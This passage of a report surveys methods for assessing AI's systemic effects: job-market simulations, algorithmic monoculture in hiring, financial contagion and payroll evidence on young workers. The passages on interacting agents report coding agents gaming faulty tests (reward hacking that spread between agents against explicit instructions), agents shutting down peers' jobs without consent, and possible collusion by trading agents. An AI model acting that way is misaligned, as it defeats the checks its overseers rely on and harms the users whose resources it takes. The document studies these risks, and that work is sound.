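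Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that studies in this field typically propose a model, show that a biased policy causes unfairness in it and then suggest a better policy, so both the problem and the solution rest on the same assumptions. The results of the lending models depend heavily on what they assume happens to people after a refusal. Liu and colleagues assume no change, Valdrighi and colleagues deduct 50 points, and Williams and Kolter assume that refusals harm the whole group. An assessor could learn more by following refused applicants for a few years than by building another model.

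### Simulating individuals

A stock-and-flow model treats everyone in a stock as average, which is a poor approximation when the outcome depends on who meets whom, as it does when people look for work. An agent-based model represents each decision-maker separately. The modeller gives each agent its own characteristics and writes rules for how it behaves. The agents then interact, so when one takes a job, that vacancy is no longer available to the others. The overall result, such as the unemployment rate, emerges from all these separate decisions and is not set by any rule. Chance affects each run, so the modeller repeats the simulation many times with different random draws and reports the average and the spread.

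*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses this method to study a job market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The model has 300 people and 25 firms that start with eight positions each. In every period, some jobs end, firms add or cut positions, and workers apply. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and choose a person over an AI in a tie. People find openings slowly, while each unplaced AI worker applies to five firms every period.

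Firms can also replace a person with an AI. A firm does so if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing the person, that is, if (w − c) × 12 > F, where w is the person's wage, c is the cost of the AI and F is the firing cost. With a wage of 1, an AI that costs 0.7 and a firing cost of 2, the saving is 3.6 and the firm replaces the person. If the AI costs 0.9, the saving is 1.2 and the firm keeps the person.

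Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI workers and 30 times without them, using the same random draws for both, so the difference in results came from the AI workers.

| Cost of AI as a share of the human wage | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | Fewer people in work | Dismissals per run | Positions at all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 7.0 | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
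| 90% | 7.5 | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

Surprisingly, cheaper AI reduces human employment less in this model. Cheap AI leads firms to expand, and people get some of the new positions. When AI costs as much as a person, firms stay smaller and dismiss nobody, but AI workers still take many of the openings because they apply so persistently. A study that counted only dismissals would find no effect when AI costs as much as a person, although that is when the effect on human employment is largest.

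The result depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 points when demand responded weakly, but when demand responded very strongly, the rise was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Fofanah says that the numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any real market, and the model's assumptions give good reasons to heed this caveat. Wages are fixed, so a person can't keep a job by accepting less pay, and the supply of AI applicants is unlimited. The model also has too few jobs from the start. Unemployment is about 32 per cent after AI arrives, which implies about 28 per cent without it. In a market with plenty of vacancies, tireless AI applicants would presumably do less harm. The surprising effect of price is best treated as a hypothesis, which economists could test by checking whether firms that adopt cheap AI go on to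 hire more people.

### Language models as simulated people

Fofanah's agents follow fixed rules, but other modellers ask a language model to decide what each simulated person would do. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning researchers should work on predicting AI's effects on jobs, describes the largest example. Chopra and colleagues (2025) simulated whether each of 8.4 million New Yorkers would take part in the labour force, then compared the totals with census and employment statistics. Modellers can place such agents in a future for which no data exist. However, *Position* warns that the agents may reflect the quirks of the language model instead of the population, and recommends using them alongside other methods to suggest and test hypotheses.

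Several studies from 2026 tested whether such agents behave like people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 language models through five games that human volunteers had already played. In one game, four players repeatedly choose how much money to put into a common pool. Eight of the 11 models tested on it contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did in the last. Reversing the order of two options changed one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

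Bin Tareaf also changed the incentives in a bargaining game. In the standard version, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In the altered version, a player who refused received 40 points, so it was better to refuse any offer below 40. Only one model moved its cut-off for accepting offers to the right place. Three never developed a cut-off, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

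These weaknesses are serious for a structural assessment, which depends on knowing how behaviour develops over many rounds and how it changes with incentives. The models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the most capable models may do better. Only one model got the bargaining game right, and it was also the only one trained to reason before answering.

Even a simulation that closely matches official statistics could be wrong about individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that language-model agents can match the way cooperation develops in a group of people without matching how willing individuals are to cooperate. A simulated city could likewise have the right employment rate but the wrong people in work. That error would matter a great deal to an assessor who wanted to know who would lose their jobs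 to AI. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) presents an open platform on which researchers can check for such errors by rerunning published human studies with simulated participants.

### Why fitting the past is not enough

Modellers have three standard ways to test whether a simulation can be trusted. Calibration means choosing the model's numbers so that its output matches known data. Sensitivity analysis means varying the numbers and rules to see whether the conclusion still holds. Validation means comparing the output with evidence that wasn't used in calibration. Bin Tareaf summarises earlier advice that modellers should say beforehand what the model has to match, at what level of detail and how closely.

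Calibration alone is weak evidence that a model is right, because different models can fit the same history. The lender with 250 new loans a year and five-year terms levelled off at 1,250 borrowers. A lender with 125 new loans a year and ten-year terms would level off at the same number, so years of records showing 1,250 borrowers would fit both models. But if new lending then stopped, the first lender would lose 250 borrowers in a year and the second would lose 125.

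Sensitivity analysis works best when the modeller varies the model's rules as well as its numbers. In Fofanah's model, halving or doubling how efficiently people find openings left the rise in unemployment between 3.4 and 4.8 points, but stopping firms from adding or cutting positions raised it to 23.7. A modeller who tested only the first assumption would have been far too confident in the results.

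AI creates a further problem for models that fit the past well. *Position* points out that estimates from historical data depend on the institutions and technology of their time. A job-market model calibrated on decades of human applicants would accurately estimate how quickly vacancies fill when each person can send only a few applications a week. It might pass validation on any year before AI agents began applying for jobs and still be badly wrong about later years. An assessor can reduce this risk by looking for places where the change has already happened and by listing the rules that the model assumes AI won't change.

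New data do not always reveal the error, because a prediction can shape the behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the result to an echo chamber, in which a system looks optimal on data it helped create. For example, a bank that refuses a whole group of applicants never learns how many would have repaid.

The best-known cautionary example of simulating society, Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969), predates all of these models. It was Forrester's first attempt to model a social system. It simulated the growth and decline of a city and concluded that building cheap housing for the poor would worsen the decline, while demolishing slum housing would help the city recover. The model represented everything outside the city as an unlimited "environment" that people could come from or leave for, so it did not track what happened to those who left.

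According to Martin and colleagues, critics objected that the model promoted the assumptions and worldview of Forrester and his collaborators, and neglected people who had lived in such cities and people with other political views. This criticism concerned what the model left out and what it counted as success, so varying the model's numbers would not have answered it. Modellers responded by developing ways to build models with groups of people who saw the problem differently. Taking this approach to a simulation of AI and jobs would mean asking workers and job seekers, before running it, which outcomes it should track and what happens to people who drop out of the labour force.

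## Modelling harm that spreads through shared and interacting systems

Developers usually test one AI system at a time, so they miss two ways harm can spread. When many organisations rely on the same model, they make the same mistakes at the same time. AI systems that respond to each other's work may also trigger behaviour in one another that they rarely show alone.

### Ten employers and one screening system

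Suppose ten employers each have a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If they judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one system that gives them all the same decision about her, the chance is 30 per cent. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same error rate in both cases, and the average number of rejections would also be the same, at three. But she needs only one job, so the chance of getting no offer matters far more to her than the average number of rejections.

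The risk depends on the number of independent judgements, not the number of employers. If two vendors with unrelated errors served five employers each, the chance of ten rejections would be 9 per cent (0.3²). With five vendors it would be 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵).

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their result as showing that firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use a separate, less accurate method. Suppose one of three applicants is strong, and a shared algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. If two employers hire the top two, one of them gets her 80 per cent of the time. If each employer instead has its own recruiter,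 who picks her out only 58 per cent of the time, and they hire in turn, one of them gets her 82 per cent of the time (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.58), because the second recruiter doesn't necessarily repeat the first one's mistake.

Other theoretical work is less pessimistic about monoculture. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* also describes a model in which monoculture can leave firms worse off but improve applicants' outcomes on average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of welfare in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. Raghavan has also become more sceptical of concerns about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere.

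How much harm a shared system adds depends on what it replaces. The figure of 6 in a million assumes ten independent judgements, but ten human recruiters who all distrust a gap in a CV would also make the same mistake.

### What hiring data show

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, and pymetrics reused their results if they applied for another job within 330 days. For each role, it trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. Most employers therefore had their own models, but the models judged an applicant on much the same evidence.

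The models rejected 41.8 per cent of applications. If each decision were independent at that rate, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would be rejected for all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10 per cent and 4 per cent. They were also significantly higher than a more careful baseline, which Bommasani and colleagues built from each position's own rejection rate.

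They compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who heard from no company matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections in their own data may therefore result from centralised screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists made their applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and ten recruiters would reject a weak one even if they decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so the data can't show how much of the 4 per cent comes from sharing a vendor.

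They also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. But people apply for only a handful of jobs. In simulations where applicants chose among jobs related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1 per cent. They would have needed only 10 if the models had been independent.

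Pooled figures can also hide harm. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and in about one position in ten the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below that level. An assessor has to look at each position separately and also follow each applicant across positions. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) similarly distinguishes the fairness of one lender's decisions from the fairness of all lenders' decisions combined.

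Employers that screen applicants with language models from different companies may still not reach independent judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make similar mistakes. According to *Monocultural Biases* (2026), their shared biases make some groups of applicants more likely than others to be rejected by every model. It cites research that attributes some of this similarity to training on human feedback.

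*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that, for many tasks, a range of models can be equally accurate but give different results for the same person. A vendor could use such models to give rejected applicants a real second opinion with little loss of accuracy. But an employer that looks only at its own error rate has no reason to ask for this.

### Contagion, forced selling and stress tests

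Finance has better-developed models of how failure spreads. The simplest is a network of debts. Suppose bank A owes 8 to bank B, which has 6 of capital to absorb losses, and B owes 5 to bank C, which has 7. If A fails and pays nothing, B loses 8, more than its capital, so it also fails. C loses at most 5 and survives. If B could recover half of what A owed, it would lose only 4 and survive. A modeller therefore needs to know who owes whom, how much capital each bank has and how much creditors recover.

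Institutions that owe each other nothing can also harm one another if they hold the same assets. Suppose a fund holds bonds worth 100, paid for with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold at most ten times its own money. If the price falls by 2 per cent, the fund has bonds worth 98 and 8 of its own money. It may now hold only 80, so it must sell 18. If many funds do the same and push the price down by another 1 per cent, each has to sell about 7 more.

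The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes this danger in government bond markets, where many hedge funds borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies. It cites market intelligence that selling by such funds contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. The episode had little effect on other markets, but in a severe crisis, forced selling could pass losses back to the banks that lend to the funds.

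Regulators use stress tests to find such weaknesses in advance. They choose a severe but plausible shock, such as a collapse in house prices, and work out what each institution would lose. A fuller test also includes losses from the defaults and forced sales that follow. An assessor can do the same for AI, using a shock such as a week-long outage of a popular model or an error that the model makes everywhere at once.

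### AI in trading

Trading systems could all sell at once because they interpret the news the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), identical agents with identical information crowded onto one option and left capacity elsewhere unused. In all 24 runs in which agents built on one model saw a record of an earlier success, every agent made the same choice. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number and sent those with low numbers to the other option, so that identical agents would have a reason to act differently.

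The Bank of England has been warning about AI in finance since at least April 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists the areas the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was then examining: banks' and insurers' core decisions, financial markets, reliance on AI service providers, and cyber attacks. Parliament's Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, including tests for herding, in which traders all move the same way.

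The warnings became more specific during 2026. In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that they might need new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee added that such agents might collude or threaten markets' supply of ready buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the full committee considered agents that respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

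These claims are all about what could happen. People and simple programs caused market crashes by selling at the same time long before AI agents existed, so an assessor needs to find out whether the agents are more alike than the traders they replace. Collusion is a separate problem because it depends on how agents respond to one another, and using more varied models might not prevent it.

### AI borrowing

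Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and their lenders could lose money if AI earns less than expected. The Bank of England's warning about this borrowing would apply even if no bank or fund used AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice as much as the year before and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's larger figure of just over $4 trillion for these companies' total exposure. This figure combines existing debts with leases, guarantees and commitments to buy equipment, and is not a forecast of losses.

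The Bank's November report calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion in sales that were paid for with its own money. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer, and a bank that lent to both companies may lose money on both loans. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, had already warned that concentrated and intertwined AI investments could lead to a fall in prices, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*.

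A network of debts is the natural model for this risk, while an agent-based model suits trading. The remedies also differ, since rules that made trading agents more varied would not help a lender whose data centre has no customers. Both risks could still contribute to the same crisis if disappointing earnings caused AI shares to fall and trading agents all sold them at once. In November the Bank judged that the UK financial system had so far been resilient.

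### Agents that change one another's behaviour

One AI agent can change the outcome for everyone in a group that shares a resource. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a game in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 20 instead, the stock recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third. In experiments with language models as the agents, replacing one of the five with a more selfish or more cooperative agent changed the shared fish stock.

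In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents wrote code for problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. The figure was 94 per cent among agents who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work.

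An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked better than rejection, provided the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled "accepted".

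Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

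The contagion also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A company that ran all its agents on a susceptible model would have both a monoculture and a contagion problem.

Agents can also leave a group worse off when each is trying to serve its own user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could talk to each other. The table gives the results for one model, Claude Opus 5.

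| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

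The causes varied. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running some other models repeatedly shut down or shrank their peers' jobs without consent. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived.

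Fairly simple measures fixed some of these failures. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a rule that an agent had to read its messages before paying. Claude Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the rule. In the clinic, better instructions raised the team's success rate to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a single one. But strangers who share a calendar may have nobody to write such rules, and they may not want one agent to serve them all.

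*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* lists a wider range of patterns to look for. Its scenario about an electricity grid covers herding by trading agents, tacit collusion (keeping prices high without any agreement), chaotic price movements, and communication that agents develop among themselves. The chaotic price movements arise among agents of different kinds, so the variety that protects job applicants from a monoculture could make a market less stable. A second scenario, about social welfare, covers implicit social scoring. These patterns come from scenarios and earlier literature, so an assessor can use them to decide where to look but not to estimate how often they occur.

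### Who uses which model

To apply these models to a real industry, an assessor needs to know which organisations use which AI model, for which decisions, and what they would do if it failed. Suppose 20 firms each handle 5 per cent of a country's card payments, and 12 of them check for fraud with the same model. If it fails and none of the 12 has a fallback, 60 per cent of payments stop. If six of them can process half their payments on an older system, the loss is 45 per cent. If the model failed because its data centre did, and four of the other eight firms use a different model hosted there and have no fallback, the loss rises to 65 per cent.

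Little of this information is public. CMS's *BoE/FCA* summarises a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. The top three providers in each category accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44 per cent of model providers and 33 per cent of data providers. These figures show concentration, but not which firms would fail together or which have a fallback. The two authorities have since carried out another survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* reports that a group of officials and firms is studying the concentration of model providers.

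Researchers studying hiring depend on vendors to share data voluntarily. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data and had no right to veto their findings, but the researchers worry that those findings will discourage other companies from sharing theirs. Regulators may be able to demand such data.

The laboratory networks of agents are also much more regular than real ones. Each of Vaid's agents had exactly six neighbours, whereas thousands of agents might read the same code repository, which could let one cheat reach them all in a single step. Other features of the experiments probably made cheating spread more easily than it would in a real workplace. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, the planted agent never stopped cheating, and no human reviewer could delete what it wrote. Paliskara and colleagues chose settings in which users' requests conflict, and they used language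 models to help write every scenario. Larger and more realistic experiments would be expensive, since running 74 of Paliskara's scenarios once, with one kind of team, already takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. A company that already uses agents could start more cheaply by checking its logs to see which agents read one another's work and how long rejected work stays where other agents can copy it.

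## Measuring the indirect effects of AI already in use

Models and laboratory experiments suggest how an indirect effect could arise, but once many people use AI, an assessor can look for the effect itself in payrolls, app stores and public records. Comparing AI users with non-users, the obvious method, fails when one person's use of AI changes another person's prospects.

### Spillovers between job seekers

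Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and employers have 300 jobs to fill. Researchers pick 500 of the job seekers at random and give them an AI system that improves their applications. Employers then hire 35 per cent of the people with AI help (175) and 25 per cent of the others (125). The trial shows a gain of 10 percentage points, but employers would have hired 300 people without the AI too, and everyone would have had a 30 per cent chance. Half of the apparent gain therefore comes from better chances for the people who got help, and half from worse chances for those who didn't.

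That loss is a spillover, an effect of AI use on people or firms that do not use it. Choosing people at random makes the two groups alike at the start but doesn't prevent spillovers. The researchers need the second group to show what would happen if nobody had AI, but it can't, because its members are competing with 500 people who do.

The remedy is to vary the share of people who get AI help from one market to another. In the table, each market has 1,000 job seekers and 300 jobs, and AI help always makes a person 1.4 times as likely to get a job as a rival without it.

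| Share of job seekers with AI help | Hired, with help | Hired, without help | Gain a trial would show | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30.0% | – | 300 |
| 25% | 38.2% | 27.3% | 10.9 points | 300 |
| 50% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 10.0 points | 300 |
| 75% | 32.3% | 23.1% | 9.2 points | 300 |
| 100% | 30.0% | – | – | 300 |

A trial inside any of the three mixed markets would find a sizable gain from the help. Only by comparing markets can we see that total hiring stays the same, and that people without help do worse as more of their rivals get it. If better applications led employers to fill vacancies that would otherwise have stayed empty, the numbers in the last column would rise.

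Labour economists worked out this design before generative AI existed. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested a job placement service for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly chose what share of eligible people in each of 235 local labour markets would be assigned to the service (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent), then drew lots within each market to decide who would get it. After eight months, people assigned to the service were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. The gains soon faded, and they came partly at the expense of eligible people who had not received the service, particularly in weak labour markets. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

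Repeating this experiment with AI would be difficult. Anyone can already buy an AI assistant, so no town could serve as the market with no users, and a remote worker in one town can take a job from someone in another. A freelance platform would be more practical because it could offer AI help to different shares of workers in separate fields, such as translation and web design.

Spillovers can also hide a benefit. If programmers who use AI fix faults in software they share with colleagues who don't use AI, those colleagues work faster too, so comparing the two groups understates AI's benefit.

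### Payroll records and young workers

Most evidence on AI and employment comes from records that employers or governments already keep. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. They then track employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

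Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more.

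The 19 per cent figure could be distorted in the same way as the job-seeker trial. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten graduates who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The two groups now employ 90 and 110. The same calculation would put exposed employment 18 per cent below its expected level, even though 200 young people still have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but that measure does not count graduates whose first job is in nursing. In their data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9 per cent, while employment in every older group grew. Young people's overall employment therefore seems to have fallen behind, but by far less than 19 per cent.

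This may explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a crisis. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café counts as employed in these figures. The survey also includes few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a modest rise.

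Economists disagree more about the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work in *The Broken Ladder*, which analyses 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. But the same occupations tend to be exposed to both. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the two together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

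Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with the ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the difference comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use professional profiles and job advertisements. Lambert and Schindler also define "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 per cent in their preferred sample, and from 19 to 6 per cent in their other sample, where it is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps something else harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mostly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes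 part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The data can't show which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had begun to decline relative to others before ChatGPT was released. By November 2022 they were roughly back at their pre-boom level. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, which the end of the boom alone would not explain.

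In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) studied official American employment records, grouped by state and industry. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rates and other monetary policy account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. The records include a worker's industry but not their occupation, so a bank's programmers and its security guards get the same exposure score.

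AI might also harm young workers without replacing them. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, by Rodgers and Kassens, compares several explanations for the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds and links about a third of it to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. In their account, employers are raising the requirements for a first job.

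The best evidence that AI contributes to the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts queries to the company's Claude models by work task and records whether the user handed the task over or worked on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over, by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation increase in such use. They found no similar decline where people mainly work alongside the AI. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. Remote work and interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

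AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some American office jobs, but the national size of the effect is unknown. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services and differed most in education, health and public administration.

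The spillover problem also affects comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for France's central bank, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms reporting intensive AI use and other firms. This is reassuring only if the heavy users have not taken business from the others. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each, and one uses AI to win customers from its rival. If both end up with 90 staff, the comparison shows no effect, although 20 jobs have gone.

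### From writing code to shipping software

Researchers can also compare people who adopt AI at different times. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, before and after they began using AI. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that complete a task on their own.

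Demirer and colleagues matched each programmer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They did not compare adopters with apparent non-adopters from the same year because some of those were probably using AI without leaving a public trace, and the rest may have been less active for other reasons. Matching across years reduces both problems, though anything else that changed programming between the two years could affect the result.

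People also tend to try a new tool when they are starting a big project, so their output would have risen anyway. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on the number of commits, the bundles of changes that programmers save. After programmers adopted Docker, which packages software, there was a lasting rise in commits of about 23 per cent. The rise for AI agents working alongside programmers was 109 per cent, which is too large for big projects alone to explain.

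The gains shrink at almost every step from code to finished software.

| What the programmer produces | Output after adopting all three generations of AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180%) |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times (up 50%) |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times (up 30%) |

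Lines of code are the least trustworthy measure, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. But the decline from commits to releases plausibly comes from the work that people still have to do. Suppose a feature takes four hours to write, four to review and two to test. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the programmer writes four times as fast, but the whole job takes seven hours instead of ten, so output rises by only 43 per cent. Even if the writing took no time, output would rise by only two-thirds.

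Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily AI output can substitute for human effort at each stage. On their measure, 0 means the two must be combined in fixed proportions, and higher numbers mean one can more easily replace the other. They estimate 0.25, so extra code is of limited use without extra reviewing. They calibrated this figure on autocomplete alone, with a model they call highly stylised. Newer agents raised the number of pull requests by more than the model predicted, which suggests that AI has begun to take over some of the later stages.

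The 30 per cent figure applies only to the minority of the sample who had published a release shortly before they adopted AI, and it covers only public projects. The figure may be different for companies' internal software.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, using a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million commits. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* puts the resulting rise in productivity at 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Beginners used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced programmers for 27 per cent, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. An assessor who treated use as a sign of benefit would have wrongly concluded that beginners benefited more.

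A sudden ban can provide a cleaner comparison, because users do not choose when it starts. After Italy's data protection authority intervened in spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks. Researchers could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries, although some Italians could get round the block. The ban was also far too short to change whom companies hired, though it could slow programmers down.

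### Markets after AI made production cheap

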